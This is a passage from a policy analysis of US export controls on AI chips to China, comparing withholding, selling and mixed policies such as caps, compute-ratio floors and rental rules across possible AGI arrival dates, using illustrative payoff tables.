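The assumption that early harm rises in proportion to chip sales is also doubtful. In an earlier estimate, large sales cut the compute ratio from 10 to 4 and shortened China's lag in compute by about one year. Selling 29 per cent as many chips would cut the ratio to about 7 and shorten the lag by roughly 0.4 of a year. The first chips shorten the lag most because China starts with so few. If early harm depends on the lag and the late benefit stays proportional to sales, withholding 71 per cent of the chips and selling the rest has a greatest regret of 7.9, hardly better than withholding everything. Selling about 22 per cent would then be best, with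 a greatest regret of 6.2. If the harm instead depends on the number of AI workers China can run, it rises in proportion to compute, and the original figure stands.

Alternating between withholding and selling is a poor substitute for a split between the two. Chatham House says the recent American reversals have produced "the worst of both worlds".

### What would reverse the ranking

The table below repeats the calculation for the three forecasts with different payoffs. The second column gives the advantage of withholding in the early, middle and late cases, and the last three columns give its expected advantage under each forecast. A negative number means selling is better.

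| Assumption | Early, middle, late | Fast | Middling | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 20, 6, −8 | 13.7 | 3.2 | −5.2 |
| No effect if AGI comes early | 0, 6, −8 | −0.3 | −2.8 | −6.2 |
| Half the effect if AGI comes early | 10, 6, −8 | 6.7 | 0.2 | −5.7 |
| Strongest effect in the early 2030s | 6, 20, −8 | 6.0 | 1.8 | −4.5 |
| Faster Chinese substitution | 20, 2, −12 | 12.5 | 0.4 | −9.0 |
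| Selling gains nothing if AGI comes late | 20, 6, −4 | 14.3 | 5.2 | −1.8 |
| Wasted lead | 10, 2, −8 | 6.1 | −0.6 | −6.1 |
| Dangerous lead | −6, −2, −8 | −5.7 | −6.2 | −7.3 |

Selling is the better policy in every row under the slow forecast, so the payoffs matter little to someone who accepts that forecast, but they matter a great deal under the middling one.

If controls come too late to affect early AGI, the early advantage is zero. Selling is then better on all three forecasts, because withholding helps only in the middle case. Assuming controls would have no early effect is too strong for finished chips, although refusals that begin in early 2027 would miss much of the early period. If that halves the early advantage, withholding leads by only 0.2 on the middling forecast, which is well within the error of these numbers. On that forecast, withholding is better only if the early advantage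 is above about 9.3.

Controls might instead matter most in the early 2030s. Swapping the early and middle advantages to reflect this weakens the case for withholding under the fast and middling forecasts, but withholding is still the better policy under both.

**Faster substitution.** Export controls may have "supercharged" China's drive for self-sufficiency, according to The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a CSIS study by Jack Whitney, Matthew Schleich and William Alan Reinsch, who warn that Chinese companies respond by designing out American parts or designing around the controls, which could make the controls a weaker barrier in the longer term. In the table, faster substitution lowers the payoff of withholding from 4 to 0 in the middle case and from −4 to −8 in the late one. Withholding is then only narrowly ahead on the middling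 forecast.

If only the late payoff changes, it has to fall to about −10 before selling wins on the middling forecast, and below −16 before it wins under minimax regret. The evidence does not settle whether the true figure is that low, and some of it suggests otherwise. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* also cites a CSIS study of thirty firms that found the controls had not harmed innovation, which weakens one reason to think lost sales are costly. And if Beijing would keep American chips out when it thinks it has time, selling gains less if AGI comes late, which strengthens the argument for withholding.

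The original payoffs assume that the United States would use a lead well. In the article that Kritik Bakis reposted, Sullivan and Feldman say that a country alone at the frontier would have to decide "how to wield and manage a lead". It could use the time to strengthen its defences and improve safety, or it could try to stop others from reaching the same capability. If Washington and the American companies gain a year and do nothing useful with it, the payoff of withholding falls to 0 in the early and middle cases. Selling is then slightly better under the middling forecast, but withholding is still better under the fast one because unrestricted sales would strengthen a rival.

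Suppose instead that a large American lead is dangerous because it frightens Beijing into a confrontation or makes the agreement to pause that alesziegler wants impossible. In the last row, withholding scores −16 in the early case and −4 in the middle one. Selling is now better in every column, so the choice no longer depends on the forecast. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a paper by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum that argues against racing to AGI because of catastrophic risks. Someone persuaded by that argument should not withhold chips merely because AGI is near, unless withholding would slow the race.

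Withholding may do some harm whenever AGI arrives, such as adding to the risk of a war over Taiwan, as ICLE describes. Any such harm must be subtracted from withholding's expected advantage over selling. On the middling forecast that advantage is 3.2, so selling becomes better if the expected harm is greater than that.

The results of these tests depend mostly on how likely AGI is to arrive early and how much withholding chips would help if it did. That benefit depends on chip deliveries, the lag in models and what governments do with a lead, and analysts have studied the last of these least.

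### Whether the early stakes are too high

Withholding wins partly because the table sets its early advantage at 20 and its late disadvantage at 8. If the early advantage is also 8 and nothing else changes, selling wins on the middling forecast by 0.4. But withholding can still win with less lopsided stakes. On the middling forecast, its early advantage needs to be only about 1.2 times its late disadvantage, though on the slow forecast it would have to be more than 15 times as large.

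The early stakes are easy to inflate. Suppose the early advantage is set at 1,000, on the ground that losing a race to superintelligence might be permanent. With a 30 per cent chance of middle arrival, the break-even chance of early AGI then drops to about 0.4 per cent, and almost everyone would have to withhold. Sarma and colleagues warn that arguments of this kind can justify nearly any amount of precaution, especially since the harms of excessive caution, such as a customer lost in 2036, are diffuse and slow to appear. Someone who thinks an American lead would be catastrophic could equally set the value at −1,000.

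Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* questions whether scenarios where AGI comes early deserve more weight. It separates the probability of each date from "leverage", meaning how much good an action would do if AGI arrived then. People who work on AI risk often assume leverage is greater if AGI comes soon, because fewer people are prepared and the danger of AI taking control is higher. Forethought replies that if AGI comes later, people can build up more resources before the critical period and have more time to improve their strategy.

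Forethought's reply suggests that the values in the late column may be too low. Customers won in 2027 might bring in others over twenty years, and a trusted supplier might keep allies in a common system of equipment controls. On the middling forecast, the advantage of selling in the late case would have to rise from 8 to more than 14.4 to reverse the result. Strong lock-in could produce that increase, but Beijing's rationing of the H200 makes it seem implausible for sales to China. It is more plausible for sales to India or Brazil, which the table leaves out.

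The payoffs measure what a decision about chips in 2027 would change, so the stakes can differ between early and late AGI even if AGI itself would matter as much in 2045 as in 2028. A chip sold in 2027 can train or run models for about five years, so the decision has a direct effect if AGI comes early and only an indirect one if it comes late. The indirect effect could still be large if withholding chips speeds up Chinese self-sufficiency.

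Withholding chips has real downsides if AGI comes late, so another argument for planning around an early date does not apply to it. A commenter on *Broad Timelines*, a forum post about uncertainty over AGI dates, expects work aimed at short timelines to do little harm if timelines turn out long, while work aimed at long timelines transfers less well. This may be true of safety research, and Sarma and colleagues make a similar argument for building the capacity to test AI systems, which is useful at any date. Withholding chips belongs with the policies they call timeline-contingent. Officials should state openly that such policies depend on a date, and review that dependence.

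### When the policy changes the forecast

The calculations so far use the same probabilities whichever policy Washington adopts, but withholding chips could change when AGI arrives and how hard China tries to build it. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to estimate how each policy would change the chances. They say officials have often ignored forecasts, partly because they cannot tell from a 20 per cent chance of an event whether their own actions would alter that chance.

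Forecasts can also influence events. Moore's Law began as an observation about computer chips and became a schedule that the industry worked to. Predictions of AGI by 2028 attract money and talent, which may bring it closer.

Withholding chips could speed up American AI. Sullivan and Feldman describe export controls as part of an implicit subsidy to American companies, because the controls hold back their strongest competitors and steer private investment towards them. When senior officials call AI leadership a national priority, companies also expect helpful rules and invest more. Withholding chips could also slow American AI if a comfortable lead let the companies spend more time on safety. Sullivan and Feldman think the United States could restrain itself more easily with no rival close behind.

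If the policy changes when AGI arrives, the calculation also needs a value for how good or bad early AGI is in itself. The original table omits this value, which made no difference while both policies faced the same chances. Suppose withholding raises the chance of early arrival from 30 to 35 per cent and cuts the chance of late arrival from 50 to 45 per cent. On the original payoffs, the expected value of withholding rises from 1.8 to 2.5. This makes hastening AGI look like a benefit, but only because the table gives withholding its best payoff in the early case.

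Suppose early arrival lowers the value of either policy by an extra *X*, because there is less time to make the systems safe. Withholding is then worth 2.5 − 0.35*X* and selling is worth −1.4 − 0.30*X*. Withholding is better only if 0.05*X* is less than 3.9, so *X* must be below 78. If withholding raises the chance of early arrival by one percentage point instead of five, *X* must be below 334.

These numbers are large compared with the 20 that separates the policies in the early case. Someone who mainly fears a Chinese lead will probably set *X* lower and go on withholding. Someone who thinks AGI before 2030 could kill everyone might set it in the thousands, and then a small change in the date outweighs everything else in the table. If withholding delays AGI instead, the same large *X* is a strong reason to withhold. People most afraid of early AGI therefore need to know whether chip controls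 hasten or delay it, and neither Anthropic nor its critics have good evidence on that.

Controls could also either discourage Beijing from racing or push it to spend more. If the extra spending erodes the American lead and cuts the early payoff of withholding from 10 to 5, withholding still beats selling on the middling forecast, but by 1.7 instead of 3.2. If it leads to a race in which both sides neglect safety, the payoffs are more like those of the dangerous lead, and selling is better at every date. China has spent heavily on chips through several changes of American policy, so its spending alone cannot show whether the controls discouraged it or pushed it to spend more.

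## Mixed policies: tiers, caps, conditions and rental

If the harm and benefit of selling AI chips to China both rise in proportion to sales, selling a fixed share of the chips China wants never does better on average than both selling none and selling all of them. To do better, a mixed policy needs harm and benefit to rise differently, so that it keeps most of what withholding achieves if AGI comes early and much of what selling achieves if AGI comes late. Since January 2025 the US government has issued three sets of rules that attempt something like this: country tiers, a sales cap with a fee, and licences for data centres that rent to Chinese companies. Others have proposed tying sales to the compute ratio or to the quality of Huawei's chips.

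### What a mixture has to achieve

The table adds a mixed policy to the two pure ones. Like the other payoffs, its numbers are invented.

| | Early: before 2030 | Middle: 2030 to 2035 | Late: after 2035 or never | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold from China | 10 | 4 | −4 | 8 |
| Sell freely to China | −10 | −2 | 4 | 20 |
| Mixed policy | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Withholding is better than the mixed policy in the early and middle cases, and selling is better in the late one. But the mixed policy is never more than 4 points behind the best choice, while the 71 per cent split can be 5.7 points behind.

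The mixed policy's expected advantage over withholding is 5 − 9*p*₁ − 6*p*₂, and its expected advantage over selling is 19*p*₁ + 8*p*₂ − 3. If the chance of middle arrival (*p*₂) is 30 per cent, the mixed policy is the best of the three when the chance of early arrival (*p*₁) is between about 3 and 36 per cent. On the middling forecast its expected value is 2.9, against 1.8 for withholding and −1.4 for selling. Withholding is best on the fast forecast, at 7.0 against 4.8 for the mixed policy, and selling is best on the slow one, at 2.7 against about 1.5.

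These results depend on the mixed policy doing better than a simple split between withholding and free sales. Moving from withholding to free sales loses 20 points if AGI comes early and gains 8 if it comes late. The mixed policy loses 4 of the 20, or one-fifth, and gains 5 of the 8, or five-eighths. A simple split that lost one-fifth of the early advantage would gain only one-fifth of the late benefit, and would score −2.4 in the late case instead of 1. For the mixed policy to do this well, the first chips sold have to win a lot of the market and add little to Chinese capability.

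With the other numbers unchanged, the mixed policy beats withholding on the middling forecast as long as its late payoff stays above −1.2, which requires it to collect at least 35 per cent of the late gain. If the first chips won no market, the late payoff would be −4. Withholding would then do better in the early and middle cases and equally well in the late one, so it would dominate the mixed policy.

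### Country tiers and security conditions

The BIS rule *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025) sorted countries into three groups. PolicyRisk's *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains* lists eighteen favoured places besides the United States, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, where companies could buy the best chips without a licence if they met certification requirements. China, Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries formed the most restricted group. Every other country received a national allocation of chips for 2025 to 2027.

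An allocation limits leakage, because a country can't pass on more chips than it receives, but it also limits sales to customers who would never pass any on. The rule put Poland, a NATO member, in the middle group with Malaysia. Allies understandably protested, which helped to end the rule. The time limit suited someone who expected AGI soon and was willing to reconsider in 2028 if it had not come.

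Small orders were exempt from the quotas. According to National Law Review, each customer could receive chips with a combined "total processing performance" (TPP) of 26.9 million a year without a licence. TPP is BIS's measure of a chip's computing power, and an H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the allowance was about 1,700 H100s. In theory, a smuggler with sixty front companies could have collected about 100,000 H100s a year.

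Data-centre operators could get more chips by accepting security conditions. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes a bargain in which companies and places willing to accept safety and security measures get access to the best American models and the large clusters needed to train them. An operator could qualify for a "national" or a "universal" authorisation. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the export regulations, an operator with universal authorisation had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries or building in a new one. Other clauses dealt with people who worked for blacklisted organisations or for the government of an arms-embargoed country.

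Rules about staff address a real danger. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Saudi agents infiltrated Twitter in 2014 and 2015 and stole sensitive information. But a company's promise cannot stop its government from seizing the data center. Buyers can also turn to other partners if the terms are too strict. While Saudi Arabia faced American chip restrictions, it expanded its joint ventures with Alibaba and the Chinese AI company SenseTime and invested $400 million in Zhipu.

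Nobody knows how well the tiers would have worked, because exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, and the Trump administration abandoned it that month. The November 2026 rule also abolished the authorisations for validated data centres, as Holland & Knight reports, so an operator can no longer earn standing access by meeting published conditions.

The UAE has kept a similar special arrangement. According to Legal 500, BIS presumes that it will approve most chip transfers there, and sales among listed companies need no licence. Such an arrangement is quicker to negotiate than a worldwide scheme, but it does not show other governments clearly what they would have to do to get the same treatment.

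### A cap and a fee

In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials judge applications to sell the H200 and similar chips to China. Under the rule, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers for use in the United States. Factories may not divert capacity from American orders to fill Chinese ones, and the buyer must screen remote users to keep out barred parties.

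The cap applies to each product separately, regardless of how many Blackwells American companies buy or how many chips China makes for itself. Phillips-Robins and Tan estimate that it could still allow as many as 2 million H200 sales. By the 2026 estimates given earlier, the United States acquires about 27 million H100-equivalents that year, while China makes or smuggles in about 2.7 million. Another 2 million for China would cut the one-year compute ratio from about 10 to under 6.

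Phillips-Robins and Tan describe the cap as a 2-to-1 ratio and think it is probably too generous. The overall compute ratio would fall to 2-to-1 only if Washington applied the same cap to every generation of chip. But if Trump allows Blackwell sales, half of American Blackwell purchases would be far more chips than half of American H200 purchases.

The fee does much less to limit sales. By October 2026, H200 servers sold in China for three times their old price, so buyers were willing to absorb a 25 per cent charge. If the fee applied to all of Nvidia's $2.4 billion in third-quarter Hopper sales to China, it raised about $600 million. Because a fee sets only part of the price, buyers still decide how many chips to take. A cap limits the number directly, so it is safer if selling moderately too many chips could do serious harm. A fee also gives the government a financial reason to keep allowing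 sales when other evidence suggests it should stop.

Neither the cap nor the fee had a real test in 2026, because Beijing let in far fewer chips than Washington allowed.

### A ratio instead of a product

Phillips-Robins and Tan write that before 2022, American officials generally tried to stay one or two generations ahead in important technologies. The first Trump administration's 2018 restrictions on Chinese chipmakers covered only the newest equipment and particular companies. The Biden administration then aimed, in Jake Sullivan's words, to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Phillips-Robins and Tan assume the second Trump administration will sell chips, and propose returning to a fixed relative advantage, measured in total compute.

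They suggest a ratio of around 8 or 9 to 1, a little below their estimate of the present ratio, 9 to 12 to 1. John Moolenaar wants a stricter rule, under which the government would approve exports only while American AI data-centre compute is at least ten times China's. Sales would stop if the ratio fell below 10 and could resume if it recovered. He sounded less open to sales in November, when he said in a statement from the Select Committee on the CCP that the most advanced chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

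Both proposals set targets for the ratio of installed stocks. To keep that ratio steady, new compute has to be added in roughly the same proportion, so one year's figures show how many legal sales each target would allow. The table uses the 2026 estimates for American and Chinese production and varies only the share of American output smuggled to China. The last three columns are in H100-equivalents.

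| Share smuggled | One-year ratio before legal sales | Room at 10 to 1 | Room at 9 to 1 | Room at 8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13 | 700,000 | 1 million | 1.4 million |
| 4% | Just under 10 | None | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| 6% | Just under 8 | None | None | None |

At a target of 9 to 1, permitted sales fall from a million chips to none as the smuggling rate rises from 2 to 6 per cent, and nobody can measure that rate to within a few points. Other inputs are just as uncertain. The Trump administration said Huawei could make 200,000 Ascends in 2025, while SemiAnalysis said about 800,000. Analysts also have to estimate how long old chips stay in use. Epoch AI's count of chips sold since 2022 puts the stock ratio at about seven to one, and at that ratio every target in the table would already forbid all sales.

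Moolenaar would have the intelligence agencies estimate the ratio once a year. Phillips-Robins and Tan doubt that the agencies are suited to this kind of commercial research, and they note that a mistake would affect a full year of orders, with effects lasting as long as the chips do. They advise officials to decide in advance which error is worse. That decision depends on when AGI might arrive, so an official who takes arrival before 2030 seriously should use a high estimate of Chinese compute, and one who doesn't can use the middle of the range.

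A ratio floor also changes incentives. Each smuggled chip would reduce the number that could be sold legally, so Nvidia would have a reason to police its distributors. But Huawei's growth would reduce that number too. The floor would allow most sales while Huawei is small, when every imported chip adds to China's total, and forbid them once Huawei has chips to spare, when an American sale might take a customer from it. That is sensible if the aim is to limit Chinese compute, but it is the opposite of what is needed if the aim is market share.

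Phillips-Robins and Tan also want to limit the quality of the chips sold by pegging it to the performance of Chinese chips. The administration reportedly planned to sell chips about 18 months behind the best, so the chips China could buy would improve as fast as Nvidia's, whereas under a peg they would improve as fast as Huawei's. In April 2026 the H200 had about 32 per cent more processing power and 50 per cent more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C, so a strict peg would have excluded the H200. Only chips that China makes in commercial quantities would count, so Huawei could not raise the limit by demonstrating a prototype.

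A peg to the quality of Chinese chips loosens as those chips improve, so it suits a long wait for AGI better than a ratio floor does. The Ascend 960 is meant to beat the H200, so if Huawei can ship it in volume, the H200 would qualify for export. But as long as Huawei cannot fill its orders, a million imported chips of 910C quality would still add to China's total computing power, so Phillips-Robins and Tan combine the peg with a cap on quantity.

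A bigger problem is that Beijing may refuse weak chips, as it did with the H20. A chip weak enough to be safe might therefore gain hardly any market share.

### Renting computing power

When a Chinese company rents computing power, the provider keeps the chips, so renting could give Washington some of what it wants from both selling and withholding them. Chinese engineers would go on working with CUDA, American suppliers would earn money, and the provider could end the contract quickly if AGI looked close. The customer would still keep any model it had already trained.

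*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how quickly access can end. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed licences to provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off the models for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. The order covered models, not chips, but a cloud company told to drop all its Chinese customers within days could face a similar problem.

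Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey in Britain, advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access and to keep open-weight models as a hedge. The main weakness of renting as a mixed policy is that such a guarantee makes American computing more attractive to customers but harder to cut off. If Washington keeps the power to end access within days, customers will pay less for it and look for alternatives sooner.

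Washington's control also depends on where the chips are. It can give orders to a data centre in Virginia but has less power over a Malaysian company in Johor. The November 2026 rule covers data centres abroad but, as National Law Review points out, not those in the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country. The rule therefore does not stop a Chinese company from renting American chips in the United States.

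### The November 2026 rule

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) is the official text of the rule. It uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence" because an executive order changed the government's vocabulary, so the term implies nothing about AGI. The rule took effect on publication in the Federal Register, which Morrison Foerster confirms was on 19 November. BIS dated its press release 15 November, and ETV Bharat reported that the rule took effect immediately.

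The rule extends an older principle to computing power that Chinese-owned companies rent. Since 2023, these companies have needed a licence for advanced chips wherever they are. BIS repeated this requirement in guidance on 31 May 2026, after the Diffusion Rule's collapse had left some doubt about it, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

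A seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre abroad that supplies more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. National Law Review calculates that 758 H200s, or 334 Blackwell B200s, would exceed the limit. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. An owner that starts serving large Chinese customers after buying the chips also needs a licence, even if it bought them from someone else. Rented computing for recommending products or videos is exempt, which helps Chinese shopping and social media companies.

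Sellers must obtain the buying data centre's own checks on the companies that rent from it, including who owns them. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, the rule presumes that the seller knows of a violation until the seller resolves the doubt. This is stricter than the January rule for the H200, under which the buyer does the screening.

The licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil brings back a form of country tier. American-owned buyers there are exempt, but monthly reports are due on sales to them, according to National Law Review. About 45 countries are now on the licence list, and the commerce secretary can add others. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status under the export rules. The Diffusion Rule would have required licences worldwide, with exceptions for friendly countries, whereas the new system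 leaves most countries alone and adds requirements where officials suspect diversion.

BIS now also interprets a 2023 control as covering data centres whose main user is a Chinese company, but a Chinese company could stay below both limits by renting 700 H200s at each of a hundred unconnected data centres that mainly serve local customers. Its 70,000 chips would have nearly as much computing power as the cluster DeepSeek plans in Inner Mongolia. The company could not easily train one large model on chips scattered like that, but it could run finished models and many small experiments. The rule therefore limits the training of leading models more effectively than it limits the number of AI workers China can deploy.

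The treatment of the five countries also has a drawback. A Malaysian operator with no Chinese customers needs a licence, while a nearby American-owned competitor does not. This keeps more chips under the control of companies that the US government can easily reach, but it may persuade Malaysian companies to turn to another supplier once one exists.

### Whether the first chips win customers

The evidence mostly suggests that sales to China don't meet the condition for the mixed policy. Suppose that free sales would cut the stock ratio from 10 to 4, as in the earlier estimate, and that the harm depends on how much China's lag in compute shrinks. To meet the condition, the mixed policy can do at most one-fifth of that harm, so the ratio can fall only to about 8.3. That ratio is within the range that Phillips-Robins and Tan recommend. By the earlier conversion, the fall would shorten China's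 lag in compute by a little over two months, and the lag in its models by perhaps two or three weeks.

On the capability side, the trade-off therefore looks acceptable. But a ratio of 8.3 allows China only about 13 per cent of the chips it would get under free sales, and those chips would have to produce five-eighths of the benefit of selling freely. If the harm depends instead on the number of AI workers, the allowance rises to 20 per cent, which is still a small share to produce so much of the benefit.

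Selling a small number of chips might be enough to maintain lock-in if it depends on the engineers who write training software, since a company needs only some American chips to keep those engineers on CUDA. Singh reports that large Chinese technology companies other than DeepSeek still rely heavily on CUDA to train their main models. But these companies can already use CUDA without licensed sales. Beijing's rationing in 2026 also steered the H200s into training, where they won the least business although they added the most capability.

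For capped sales to China under those conditions, a late payoff of about −3 seems more realistic than 1. On the middling forecast, the mixed policy would then be worth 0.9, half as much as withholding. If Beijing lets in so few chips that they hardly matter, the early payoff rises towards 10 and the late one falls towards −4, making the mixed policy nearly equivalent to withholding but with more administrative work. The estimate would be higher if Chinese companies could buy H200s for any purpose, or if Huawei lost orders as a result.

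The condition is easier to meet in third countries. A chip sold to a Brazilian bank wins a customer and adds nothing to Chinese compute unless someone smuggles it or rents it to a Chinese company. Beijing cannot ration these sales. The payoffs above cover only sales to China, so this policy would need its own table. The idea is that rules about who uses the chips can reduce the harm without losing most of the customers. This is also why a government might withhold chips from China, control rental and sell fairly freely elsewhere. The case weakens if most of the demand in places like Malaysia turns out to have been Chinese.

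Chatham House argues that repeated changes in American policy have produced "the worst of both worlds," but it still recommends a combination of controls. It would add limits on the compute available for training, restrictions on what users can ask of powerful models and at what scale, and identity checks on cloud customers, because evading all of these at once is harder than evading one or two.

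The charge does apply to a mixed policy that changes every few months, because customers who expect another reversal have little reason to depend on American supply. The June order to Anthropic is a warning. It controlled access to models, one of the layers Chatham House favours, but the United States imposed it alone, and allies were among those who lost service.

### Signals for changing course

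If a mixed policy is meant to suit several possible AGI dates, the government should adjust it as the date becomes clearer. The table lists some developments that should prompt a change. The chip delays come from Grunewald's estimates and from the H200, which took about eight months to go from approval to delivery.

| Signal | What it suggests | Change to the mixture | Time before the change has much effect |
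|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems finish software projects lasting several weeks, or do more than half of AI research | Early arrival is more likely | Stop new chip licences and end large rentals to Chinese companies | Weeks for rentals; one to two years for chips |
| Licence applications reveal more renting than analysts assumed | China has more compute than the ratio implies | Lower the sales cap or the rental threshold | Weeks for rentals; one to two years for chips |
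| Huawei ships the Ascend 960 in large numbers | China is replacing foreign chips faster | Permit chips of similar quality if AGI still looks distant | About eight months |
| H200 prices in China fall while imports stay low | The shortage is easing, so sales may start to take orders from Huawei | Allow more sales if AGI still looks distant | About eight months |

The November rule should improve the information behind the second signal. Sellers must now ask data centres who rents from them, and operators above the threshold must apply for licences. The figures will be incomplete because they leave out rentals below the threshold, data centres in the United States and anyone who gives false information.

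The first signal is the most important and the hardest to use. Suppose AI systems start doing most AI research in 2028 and AGI follows in 2029. Refusing to sell chips in 2028 would weaken Chinese models in 2029 or 2030, too late for much of the effect to matter. Ending rentals would work faster. If the same signal came in 2030 and AGI in 2033, a ban on chip sales would have time to work. Adjusting the policy mix later is therefore reasonable in the middle and late cases, but in the early case the policy's effect depends on how strict it is at the start.

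The US government can act quickly once it has decided to, but deciding takes much longer. The November rule took effect three days after its release, and Anthropic's customers lost service within days of the order in June. But according to ETV Bharat, the Commerce Department opened an investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed's sites with Singapore's police the next month. It did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until November 2026, after the scandal over Huang.

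An automatic rule would reduce the need for such decisions. Moolenaar's floor is one, since sales would stop when the ratio fell below 10, but it responds to compute and not to signs that AGI is close. Short licences have a similar effect. Sales under a three-month licence stop unless someone renews it, whereas an open-ended licence lets chips keep flowing while departments argue. Stopping is the better default for China if the early stakes are as large as the table assumes, but it would give customers in Brazil a good reason to buy elsewhere.

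Ending rentals is the fastest response, but it may have the weakest legal basis. WilmerHale notes that BIS used to advise that its rules did not cover supplying computing power, and that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new authority from Congress. A data centre that loses its business could argue that BIS's earlier advice was correct.

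The November rule gives data centres that already supply large Chinese customers until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, and this deadline will be an early test. Legal 500 notes that the rule does not specify what happens to a data centre that applied in time and is still waiting for an answer.
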